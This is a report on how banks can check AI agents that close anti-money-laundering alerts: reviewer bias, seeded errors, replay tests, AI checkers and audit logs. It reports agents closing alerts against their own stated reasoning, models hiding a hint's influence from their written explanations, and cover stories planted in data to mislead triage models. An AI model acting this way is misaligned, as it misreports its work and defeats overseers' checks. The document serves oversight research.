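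Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no reliable loss in the ability to tell targets from other objects. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target. A bank reviewer who has just passed 300 sound closures may likewise want more proof before objecting to the next one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also give up sooner when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image. The equivalent in a bank file would be stopping at the first innocent explanation.

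The effect seems to apply to professionals too, as Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between them and novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women, close to the invented bank's two wrongful closures per 1,000. In most laboratory studies, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of images, and few studies went below 1%.

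The effect has also failed to appear in some experiments, and the main reason seems to be a lack of feedback. The shift was larger when researchers told people after each answer whether it was right. The effect disappeared without feedback in studies of cancer cells and road hazards that Caruso and colleagues describe. It reversed in some classification tasks without feedback, and people began to count more things as targets when real ones became scarce. Early studies with radiologists gave mixed results. The average effect may also be too high, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

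These findings may be less reassuring than they seem, because quality assurance reviewers know from monthly reports that errors are rare, even though they rarely learn whether a closure they passed was right. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment with a similar arrangement. Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them in advance how common cancer cells would be. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancer cells.

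Alert review is more like classifying a cell than finding a gun in a suitcase, because nothing is hidden and the person must judge what they see. But classifying a cell takes seconds, and the students doing it have no checklist, so the size of the effect in banks is unknown, though the direction is probably the same.

### Hiding the first decision

In a blind re-review, a person examines the case without seeing the AI agent's decision or its reasons. The reviewer gets the transactions, customer records and earlier alerts, decides whether to close or escalate the case, and writes down why. The bank then reveals the agent's decision and compares the two.

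A reviewer who sees only closed cases knows the agent's decision even if the bank removes the agent's notes. To make the review blind, the bank has to mix in cases the agent escalated. The invented bank's agent escalates 5,000 alerts a month, 800 of them correctly. If the bank adds a random 500 of the 5,000 to the 500 closed cases, about 81 of the 1,000 cases (8%) will need action, instead of one in 500. This should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, although it doubles the number of cases to review. The bank must still estimate the closure error rate from the closed cases alone.

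There is little direct evidence that blind re-review catches more errors. Dratsch's experiment supports the idea indirectly by showing how much seeing a wrong answer can reduce accuracy. In hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls for experiments that compare people working alone with people who see an AI's prediction, with and without a rationale linked to evidence. A bank could make a similar comparison by randomly assigning files with known answers to blind or ordinary review.

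Blind review also takes a lot of work if the reviewer has to investigate from scratch. If the agent has assembled the file, the review is less blind because the agent chose what the reviewer sees. A compromise is to review most of the sample in the ordinary way and a random part of it blind. If the blind reviewers find an error rate twice as high as the ordinary reviewers do, the ordinary reviewers are probably deferring to the agent.

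### Planting known errors

A seeded case is one with a known right answer that the bank puts in the queue without telling the reviewer which one it is. Airports have used this method for years through Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, but the performance data are secret.

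Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students who searched for letters on a screen. Real targets appeared in 10% or 20% of trials, and the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that contained a target. Detection of the real targets rose in two of the four experiments, from about 68% to 76% in one and from about 69% to 74% in the other. False alarms stayed rare.

The benefit did not spread to other targets. In one experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, but when every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding an O. A bank that plants only cash-deposit cases may therefore leave its reviewers just as likely to miss a suspicious wire transfer. The letters were deliberately very different, though, and Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help people find anything in that category. Nobody knows whether money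 laundering works as such a category.

Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform that pays people to label medical images. Cancer cells made up 20% of the images the platform wanted labelled. The labellers also saw images with known answers, and learned after each one whether they had been right. When half of the known images showed cancer cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancer cells in the images the platform wanted labelled and raised more false alarms.

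These results also help explain why findings on feedback differ. Reviewers who get feedback on every file mostly learn that nothing was wrong, which strengthens their expectation that nothing will be. Feedback on a missed seeded case weakens that expectation, and Becker and colleagues recommend giving it immediately. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, also favours giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

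If the bank adds 25 seeded wrongful closures to its monthly sample of 500, about 5% of the cases reviewers see will be wrong. After two months it will have the 50 known cases needed for the correction at the start of this section. The bank must exclude the seeded cases from its error count and make them hard to recognise, perhaps by altering real files from past lookbacks. The measured detection rate will probably be too high, because the bank can seed only the kinds of mistake it already knows about.

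### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each recognise 70% of wrongful closures and their misses are independent, at least one of them will catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

Two reviewers may miss the same cases. Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, so a bank that already pays for double review may gain little from planting them except a measure of how often its reviewers miss cases.

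The way a bank combines reviewers' judgements affects how many wrongful closures it catches. Epping and colleagues found that when 10% of images showed cancer cells, the average student missed 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting magnifies whatever most people do, including their mistakes. A bank should therefore send a file to a senior investigator if either reviewer objects, rather than rely on a majority vote.

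Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no can also help. In the field experiment, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine labellers missed 28% of cancer cells when cancer cells made up 20% of the known images, matching the real share. When labellers gave probabilities, and the researchers used the known images to correct for their tendency to guess too low, the combined answers missed about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%. A bank is unlikely to have nine people read each alert, and correcting each labeller separately increased individual misses. But a reviewer who writes "30% likely to be wrong" records the kind of doubt that EduPanel's experts often left out of their ratings.

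Banks that use double review usually report how often the reviewers agree, but that figure is nearly useless when errors are rare. Suppose two people each read the same 10,000 closed files, 20 of which were wrongly closed. Each finds 14 of the 20, and 10 of those are the same files. They disagree on only eight files and agree on 99.92%. But if the second reviewer had approved every closure without reading the file, the two would have agreed on 99.86%.

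Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer flagged 14 files at random, they would agree on about 99.72% of files. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.71 for the two careful reviewers and zero for the one who read nothing.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If the second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 14, their detection rate is about 10 ÷ 14, or 71%, so the total is about

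14 × 14 ÷ 10 ≈ 20

Between them, the two reviewers found 18 wrongful closures, so about two remain. This estimate holds only if the reviewers make independent mistakes and a senior investigator has removed the false alarms. If both found the same 14 because the other six look innocent to anyone, the formula would give a total of 14, even though they had missed six.

### Time, rotation and incentives

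The main argument for limiting reviewers' workload is that checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. Extra time may not be enough, though. Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing people to answer more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets. An eye tracker that showed searchers which parts of the screen they had not yet examined did not help either.

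These experiments did not test rotation. A bank might rotate reviewers so that they do not get used to one agent's style of explanation or check the same colleagues for years, but rotation could move people away from products they know well. The bank can measure the effect of rotation, or of a daily limit on files, by comparing how many seeded cases reviewers catch before and after the change.

Bonuses may help reviewers a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal across targets, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did. A bonus for each error found would encourage false alarms unless the bank paid only for errors that a senior investigator confirmed.

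### What an override rate shows

When analysts review an agent's recommendations, the bank can count how often they reject one. This override rate is easy to collect, but it depends on the analysts as well as the agent. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that the agent works well, although managers may read it that way. The table shows three invented banks that each review 100,000 recommended closures and have the same override rate.

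| Agent's error rate | Share of errors analysts catch | Needless overrides | Override rate | Wrongful closures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | All | None | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1% | 20% | None | 0.2% | 800 |
| 0.2% | None | 200 | 0.2% | 200 |

An override rate of zero is also hard to interpret for a single analyst. If an analyst reviews 1,000 recommendations with a 0.2% error rate, there will be two mistakes to find on average, but there is a 14% chance of none. A perfectly careful analyst will therefore sometimes have the same record as one who approves everything without checking.

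High override rates are also ambiguous. The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues often rejected the AI's advice, partly to suit their own preferences, and earned no more than those without AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode a hiring test's recommendations more often tended to make worse hires. If a bank set its analysts a minimum override rate, they would probably make more needless overrides.

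A bank learns more by checking the overrides themselves and by planting wrong closure recommendations among the real ones. If each bank in the table planted 50, analysts at the first would catch all 50, at the second about 10, and at the third none.

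## How AI systems perform when tested on past cases

A replay test runs an AI system on cases that people have already decided and compares its decisions with theirs. A bank can use one to learn something about an AI agent before the agent closes any live alerts.

### Replay tests and parallel running

The restaurant's bank could run a replay test like this:

1. It picks a past period, say January to March, and fixes the agent's version, its instructions and the results that will count as a pass.
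2. It leaves out any alerts it used to set up the agent, because the agent would probably do unusually well on them.
3. It restores each customer's records to what they were on the day of the alert.
4. The agent decides every alert without seeing the analyst's disposition or notes.
5. The bank counts the alerts that both escalated, both closed, only the agent escalated, and only the analyst escalated.
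6. Senior investigators reread the alerts on which the two disagreed and decide who was right.

Old records are hard to restore properly. If a bank closed a launderer's account after reporting it, the "closed" status reveals the answer. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found a less obvious clue in PaySim, a synthetic dataset of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. The fall in the sender's balance matched the amount sent almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate transactions. A classifier given the sender's balances scored 0.998 out of 1 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranked frauds above other transactions. Sharma removed those fields because real fraud is unlikely to follow the same pattern.

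In parallel running, the agent and the analysts work on the same new alerts each day. The agent records a decision on each one, but its decisions have no effect, and the analysts decide as usual without seeing them. The bank compares the results at the end of the month. Nobody has to reconstruct old records, and the agent cannot see later events because they have not happened yet. The trial also shows whether the agent can handle late or incomplete data. However, the bank has to pay for both the agent and the analysts, and rare kinds of laundering may not turn up during the trial.

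After these tests, a bank can limit the agent to the kinds of work it did well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives a sample profile for an agent that handles only two kinds of retail alerts, structuring and rapid movement of funds. The agent may recommend a disposition, but an analyst must approve it, and the agent breaches the profile if it tries to close a case. When the bank updates the agent, it can replay the old cases to check for new mistakes. The bank also needs to add fresh cases, because developers may tune the agent to pass the old ones.

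A replay test can support a claim about recall with far fewer cases than a sample of closures. A bank can collect 300 past cases that analysts found to need action and see how many the agent escalates. If the agent escalates all 300, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 1%. The invented bank would have to review about 37,000 closed cases without finding an error to show the same 99% recall. But the replay result applies only to the kinds of case that analysts caught.

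### Hawk's agent at Alviere

Alviere, a financial products company, tested an investigation agent from the anti-money-laundering software vendor Hawk on three months of past alerts from four business lines. According to Hawk's *Agentic AI for AML Investigations*, the agent escalated every alert that Alviere had confirmed as a true positive and recommended closing 98% of the alerts that analysts had judged false positives.

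The account comes from Hawk, which has an interest in a good result, and it does not give the number of alerts. The size of the test matters because an agent with a perfect score on 30 confirmed true positives could still have a miss rate of up to 10%, while with 300 the limit would be 1%.

Hawk says that the agent caught "13 missed risks". If all 13 were among the 2% of supposed false positives that the agent did not close, analysts must have closed more than 500 alerts. This inference is rough, and it can't be used to estimate the number of true positives.

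In one example, an account looked clean by itself, but the agent found that it dealt with another account that sent money back and forth within the same second and had an earlier money-laundering alert or case. In another, a $500 transfer led the agent to an account that received cash and sent it to Mexico and to a broker with no apparent connection to the customer. An analyst with a long queue could easily miss both, so agents may be better than busy people at following an account's counterparties.

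Hawk's *AML Investigative Agent* (2026), a PDF version of the case study, claims "Greater Decision Accuracy than Analysts Alone" on its cover. That claim depends on the agent's extra finds being right, and Hawk does not say who judged them or whether any led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). If they were right, Alviere's analysts had wrongly closed some of the alerts used to score the agent.

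FinTech Global's *Hawk’s AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* concludes that "no real risk slipped through unnoticed", but the test cannot show this because it counted a launderer's alert as correctly closed if the analysts and the agent had both closed it.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the invented bank's analysts used to decide all 105,000 alerts each month. In one month, 1,000 alerts needed action, and the analysts escalated 800 of them and wrongly closed 200. The bank runs that month's alerts through two AI agents, both of which close every harmless alert.

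| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates, of the 800 cases analysts caught | 800 | 800 |
| Escalates, of the 200 cases analysts missed | 0 | 150 |
| Recall according to the analysts' decisions | 100% | 100% |
| Needless escalations according to the analysts' decisions | 0 | 150 |
| True recall | 80% | 95% |

Agent B is much better, but it scores worse because the bank counts its 150 extra finds as mistakes. No agent can score higher on this test than one that copies the analysts perfectly. A bank that trains an agent on past decisions also rewards it for copying the analysts.

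Rereading the cases where an agent and the analysts disagreed corrects part of this. Investigators would find that Agent B was right about the 150 cases, but nobody would reread the 50 that both it and the analysts closed, so its recall would appear to be 100% instead of 95%. Agent A never disagreed with the analysts, so none of its cases would be reread and it would keep its perfect score.

A bank learns what a case really was only if someone pursued it, and people chose which cases to pursue. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

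Live results can have the same weakness. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. In one month of live use, more than 89% of the alerts it showed to analysts were worth pursuing, compared with 61% for the bank's existing rules, so analysts wasted less time. But nobody investigated the accounts the system did not flag, so the results do not show what share of the mules it found.

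To correct the answer key, a bank has to reread a random sample of the alerts that both the agent and the analysts closed, preferably without showing reviewers either decision. For Agent A, 200 of the 104,200 alerts in that group were wrongly closed, so a sample of 500 would include about one error. The bank therefore still needs large samples to find errors among closed cases, even if it runs a replay test.

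### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid the problem by constructing the cases themselves. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested language models on synthetic money-laundering alerts. A model working alone escalated 60% of the alerts it should have, and only 31% of its escalations were right. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was about 0.41. The full system made the model cite evidence for its claims and checked whether its decision changed sensibly when the researchers altered a fact. It scored 0.62, which is still poor for a system that closes alerts by itself.

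A more careful test, Huyut's *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), covers sanctions screening, in which a bank compares customers' names with lists of people it may not deal with. Huyut invented 12,200 customers, including 1,200 based on people on the British and EU lists. Some had Turkish spellings, typing errors or slightly wrong dates of birth. A name search raised 7,383 alerts, and three models that a bank could run on its own computers (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B) decided each one under a written policy.

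With the standard name search, the models failed to escalate between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert. They also sent far fewer innocent customers for investigation than a fixed rule that checked only dates of birth. The rule escalated 298 of 1,653, and Gemma escalated seven.

Huyut registered a safety test in advance. A model would pass if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points above the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed at first, but they failed once 21 customers with faulty data were excluded. Huyut had noticed that the rule missed 1.8% of the listed people, when it should have missed none. The program that generated the customers had given those 21 customers dates of birth that conflicted with the lists. The rule had correctly closed their alerts, but the answer key counted the closures as errors. Without these customers, the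 rule missed nobody.

Even someone who builds the test cases can get the answer key wrong, and here a mistake affecting 21 of 12,200 customers reversed the result. Banks could look for such mistakes the way Huyut did. If a fixed rule can answer some cases with certainty, any apparent error it makes on those cases is a reason to check the key.

The models made different mistakes. DeepSeek usually treated small date differences as conflicts, although the policy told it not to. Gemma often took a reordered or mistyped name for a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly wrote that the name and date were compatible but still closed the alert. A reviewer who read only that reasoning would have found nothing wrong. The name search missed more listed people than any model did. It found only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings.

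These miss rates are lower than the invented bank's 20%, but comparing names and dates is easier than deciding whether a restaurant's cash is legitimate. Closure error rates are even less comparable. About 1% of the customers Gemma cleared were listed, because the test contained so many listed people. If an agent missed the same share of the cases needing action at the invented bank, about 15 of its 104,000 closures would be wrong, or 0.014%.

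An AI agent that investigates a case does not always do better than a simple classifier. Sharma tested an agent on 60 transactions, half of them fraudulent, for which a classifier's score had been inconclusive. The agent could look up that score, related accounts and similar past cases. It got 65.0% right and the classifier alone got 71.7%, a difference of only four cases, which could be due to chance. But when the agent overruled the classifier, it was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent explanation each time.

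*AMLBench* (2026) uses real incidents on blockchains, but it tests whether agents can trace funds rather than whether they close the right alerts.

### Evidence from computer security

Computer security teams also get many alerts that are mostly harmless, and researchers can stage attacks to learn which alerts matter. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems and had a language model triage the alerts. The model removed 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also closed every alert for 31 to 44% of the attacks, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. It missed more attacks when attackers put cover stories in fields they controlled, which a money launderer could also try in a payment reference.

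*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a staged attack. It gave GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, in five arrangements. The simplest let the model run a few searches before deciding. The others let it search for longer, vote among several investigations, or review its own answer.

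The simplest arrangement did best. About 92% of its closures were correct, but it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst arrangement missed 70.2%.

The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When set up to search step by step, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if it found no records and 30.3% if it found some. An agent could make the same mistake with the restaurant if it looked for card takings under the wrong account number and found nothing suspicious. The model also did not consistently search harder before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert normally ends the investigation.

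GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models would probably do better. In the test, two types of alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a rule that escalated those two types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The result shows that the model could miss an obvious pattern, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent would miss a subtle one.

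### When the same case gets different answers

An AI agent may close an alert on one run and escalate it on the next, even if nothing in the file has changed. A test that replays each past case only once will not reveal this. A bank can measure it by running the same cases several times and counting how often the answers match. This takes little work because the bank doesn't need to know the right answers.

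The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* summarises figures from McKinsey's October 2026 report. Consistency ranged from 72% to 100% across published evaluations. In the weakest evaluation, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. One bank ran ten evaluations of its customer onboarding process and set minimum standards of 80% accuracy and 70% consistency.

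Those standards would be far too low for closing alerts. At the invented bank, a program that closed every alert would be 99% accurate and perfectly consistent. Onboarding also includes easier tasks, such as copying details from a document. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese account of the report, reports that AI did worse at tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour made sense. It adds that the findings come mainly from projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026.

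Running an agent several times on the same alert can catch some mistakes. If the agent closes a launderer's alert in one run out of four, and the runs are independent, it will close the alert three times in a row only 1.6% of the time. A bank could therefore run each alert three times and escalate it if any run did, although this would triple the computing cost and add needless escalations. Repeated runs would not help with a launderer whose alert the agent closes every time.

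### Having AI check every closure

AI review is attractive because human checking is expensive. For a customer service task in banking, McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of an AI agent's variable running cost, and use of the model for 20 to 25%. The split may be different for alerts. According to The Tribune, McKinsey thinks banks could cut such costs by more than half with measures that include checking a sample instead of every output. It cautions that regulated work needs more care.

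McKinsey also expects banks to use AI for some of the checking. It estimates that quality assurance and traceability may take up 30 to 50% of a network of agents, according to The Tribune. McKinsey's earlier article *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* recommends putting a quality assurance agent in every group of agents and also checking quality on a sample basis.

A checking system can read every file and catch occasional slips, missing records and conclusions that do not follow from the evidence. Some of these checks do not need AI. Huyut points out that simply comparing Qwen's written assessments with its decisions would catch the alerts it closed against its own reasoning.

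How the bank arranges the check also matters. When Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own answers, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. A version that asked itself checking questions corrected 25 and got 132 right ones wrong. They also built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion without seeing its private reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the earlier arrangements. But they designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones.

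Even a separate checker may share the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A bank that buys the best agent and the best checker may therefore get two systems that make the same mistakes. Changing the type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the errors that another kind of AI judge made confidently on grading tasks.

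Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the overlap. The errors of their ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In the security test, the misses of the five GPT-4.1 arrangements overlapped in a similar way. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about nine expected if their misses had been independent. The overlap arose partly because some alerts were harder for all of them.

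In the earlier example, the invented bank's checking system flags 900 closures, including 140 of the 200 that were wrong. People can read all 900 in about 150 hours and reopen the 140, which raises recall from 80% to 94%. That is a large improvement for the time spent. But 60 wrongful closures remain among the 99,100 that both systems passed, and the bank can't learn from either system how many remain.

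People still need to read a random sample of those 99,100 cases. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. With the checker, the bank would need about 1,270 reviews without an error, instead of 1,500, to show that recall is at least 80%, and it would get that result nearly half the time instead of 5% of the time.

Human review of the sample also tests the checker. Suppose an update made the checker share more of the agent's weaknesses, so that it caught only 40 of the 200 wrongful closures each month instead of 140. A manager might think the drop meant that the agent had improved. If people read a random 500 of the passed closures each month, they would find about ten errors in a year, compared with about four before the update.

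## What audit trails record and what they can prove

A reviewer who opens one of these randomly chosen closures needs to know what data the agent had and what it did when it closed the case. The bank's live systems may not show that a month later, because customer profiles change, late transactions arrive and vendors replace their models. The reviewer depends on the audit trail, which records the data, system version, reasoning and people that produced the decision.

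### One closed alert

Suppose the invented bank's agent closed the restaurant's alert in March, and the closure turned up in April's random sample. A full record of the case might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What a reviewer could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Cash-deposit rule, version 4, weekly run of 13 March | Why the case arose |
| Data as they stood | Four deposits, 3–12 March, $36,500 in total; data loaded 12 March, 23:00 | What the agent could have known |
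| Lookups, with inputs and results | Deposits in March 2025: four. Festival calendar: 5–15 March. Card takings, account ending 4471: no records | Whether the agent checked the right things |
| Model, instructions and settings | Model version 3.2, instructions version 17, settings as sent | Which other closures came from the same setup |
| Score and threshold | Score 22; close below 50 | Whether the closure followed the bank's policy at the time |
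| Output | Closed 13 March, 06:02 | What the agent decided, and when |
| Stated reasons | Deposits match last year's festival trade; card takings show nothing unusual | Which claims to check |
| Human action | Reviewer 0412 opened the file on 9 April at 10:20, read the card statement, and reopened the case at 10:42 | Whether a person looked, when, and at what |

The restaurant's card account ends in 4417. The agent searched for 4471 by mistake, found no records, and reported that card takings showed nothing unusual. The reviewer looks up the right account, sees that card takings did not rise during the festival, and reopens the case.

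The reviewer can trace the mistake because the record includes the account number the agent searched for and the result. If the log listed only the names of the tools, it would show a card-takings lookup and the closure would look well researched. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a similar case, a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same synthetic data problem three times. It used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision each time. But in one run it searched past cases with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

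The log should also show whether a lookup found no records or failed, and it should keep abandoned attempts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a record that omits an agent's first attempt to send an email. A policy check blocked that attempt, and a person then approved a changed version. If the restaurant's agent first chose to escalate, hit an error, and closed the case on its second try, the reviewer would want to see both attempts.

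Audit trails also need detail about human actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss how people exercised their oversight. An entry that reads only "approved, 10:42" would not show whether the analyst had opened the card statement.

### Finding other affected cases

Once the bank knows about the swapped digits, it has to find other closures with the same fault. It can search for every case where the agent looked up card takings and found no records, although the customer has a card account. If that search returns 340 cases, people can read them all in about 57 hours. If the bank did not log the lookups, it might have to reread everything the agent closed under version 17 of its instructions. Two months of closures would be 200,000 files, which would take more than 33,000 hours to read.

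A reviewer can understand one case from a well-written paragraph, but the bank needs separate, searchable fields to find hundreds of similar cases. It also needs a history of the AI system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommended an unsuitable product months before anyone complained. Investigators would need to know which model version, instructions and settings were in use for that customer, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineers' tools and email threads.

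### Showing that reviews took place

A supervisor who asks about sample review needs evidence about the whole sample, so the bank should keep the list of closures it drew from, the method and random seed it used, and the result of every review. The supervisor can then repeat the draw and check that nobody swapped an awkward file for an easier one.

The bank's claim also has to be specific enough to check. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim about an agent needs four things:

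- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding whether the claim is true

The claim "People review our AI's closures" would be easier to check if it included the date, the policy version, who did the review and how the cases were chosen. For example, a firm could claim that in April, under version 3 of its review policy, a person outside the investigations team opened and decided each of 500 cases drawn at random from the 100,000 the AI closed in March. The case system's access log and the results file would settle whether this was true.

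A bank's claim that people reviewed all 500 sampled files is false if a complete access log shows that nobody opened three of them. To support the claim, the bank needs evidence for all 500. If the bank lost a week of the access log, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, because a missing entry does not prove that nobody did the review, and would report the lost log as a separate failing. Even complete records would not show whether the reviewers understood what they read.

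### Logging duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation using the system. Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for some biometric systems.

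Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Like the Act's oversight duties, these duties start in December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and probably do not cover alert triage at banks. Even where they apply, logs kept for only six months would not go back far enough for a lookback on a fault that began a year earlier.

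US rules require a bank to keep each suspicious activity report (SAR) and its supporting documents for five years from filing. The same period applies to most other records required under Bank Secrecy Act rules. But a bank does not have to document a decision not to file, and if it does, a short statement will usually suffice, according to FAQs issued jointly by several agencies, including the NCUA (2025), which supervises US credit unions. A bank may therefore have to keep evidence for five years on a case it reported, but only a sentence, or nothing, on one it wrongly closed. The transaction records may survive, but there may be no record of what the agent looked up.

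The agencies were responding to a complaint about workload. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a Treasury official acknowledging the industry's view that the expected documentation had become "increasingly onerous". Workload is a good reason to spare analysts from writing long notes on harmless alerts, but a weaker reason to keep thin records of an AI agent's work, because software can record its own lookups without taking up an analyst's time.

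Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. In September 2026 the European draft standard on AI logging, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval, and the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events the system's users need for monitoring.

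The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has published drafts on agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one draft that defines a common format for agent audit logs, with optional digital signatures. Zhao examined another draft, on agents' identities and permissions, and found that its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could omit the account number that exposed the restaurant's wrongful closure.

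### Accurate logs of wrong data

A log can be complete and still describe a decision made on wrong data. Suppose the agent had copied the number correctly, but the bank's customer database wrongly listed the card account as 4471. The agent would have searched for that account, received an empty result, and closed the case under the bank's policy. The log would record each step accurately and its entries would all agree, so a reviewer could not detect the mistake from the log alone.

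Reviewers can find such errors only by checking sources outside the log. They can compare the account number with the one on the card company's statements, or the number of transactions in the monitoring system with the number in the core banking system. The time of the last data load, which is in the sample record, helps with the second check because it shows which transactions the agent should have been able to see.

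Logs can also be wrong about the system. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reanalysed 2,957 runs of AI agents on synthetic alerts and data problems. The logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, which is meant to make output less random, but the software had never sent that setting. When the software could not extract a decision on an alert from an agent's answer, it recorded "investigate", and the logs did not show which decisions it had filled in this way. If a bank's software filled in "close" instead, it would close cases that no agent had decided to close. The bank should log what its software sent to the model and received back, and mark any default the software adds.

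### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The agent's written reasons are the easiest part of the record to read, but they may leave out what led to the decision. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

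Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models' outputs acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. For hints that invite a model to agree with the user, the average rate was 53.9%.

Which text the bank keeps also matters. Many models write out their thinking before giving a final answer. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in their thinking in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. A bank that stores only the agent's closing note may therefore lose the most informative part, and some vendors supply only a summary of the thinking. Even the full text may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper,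 cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning.

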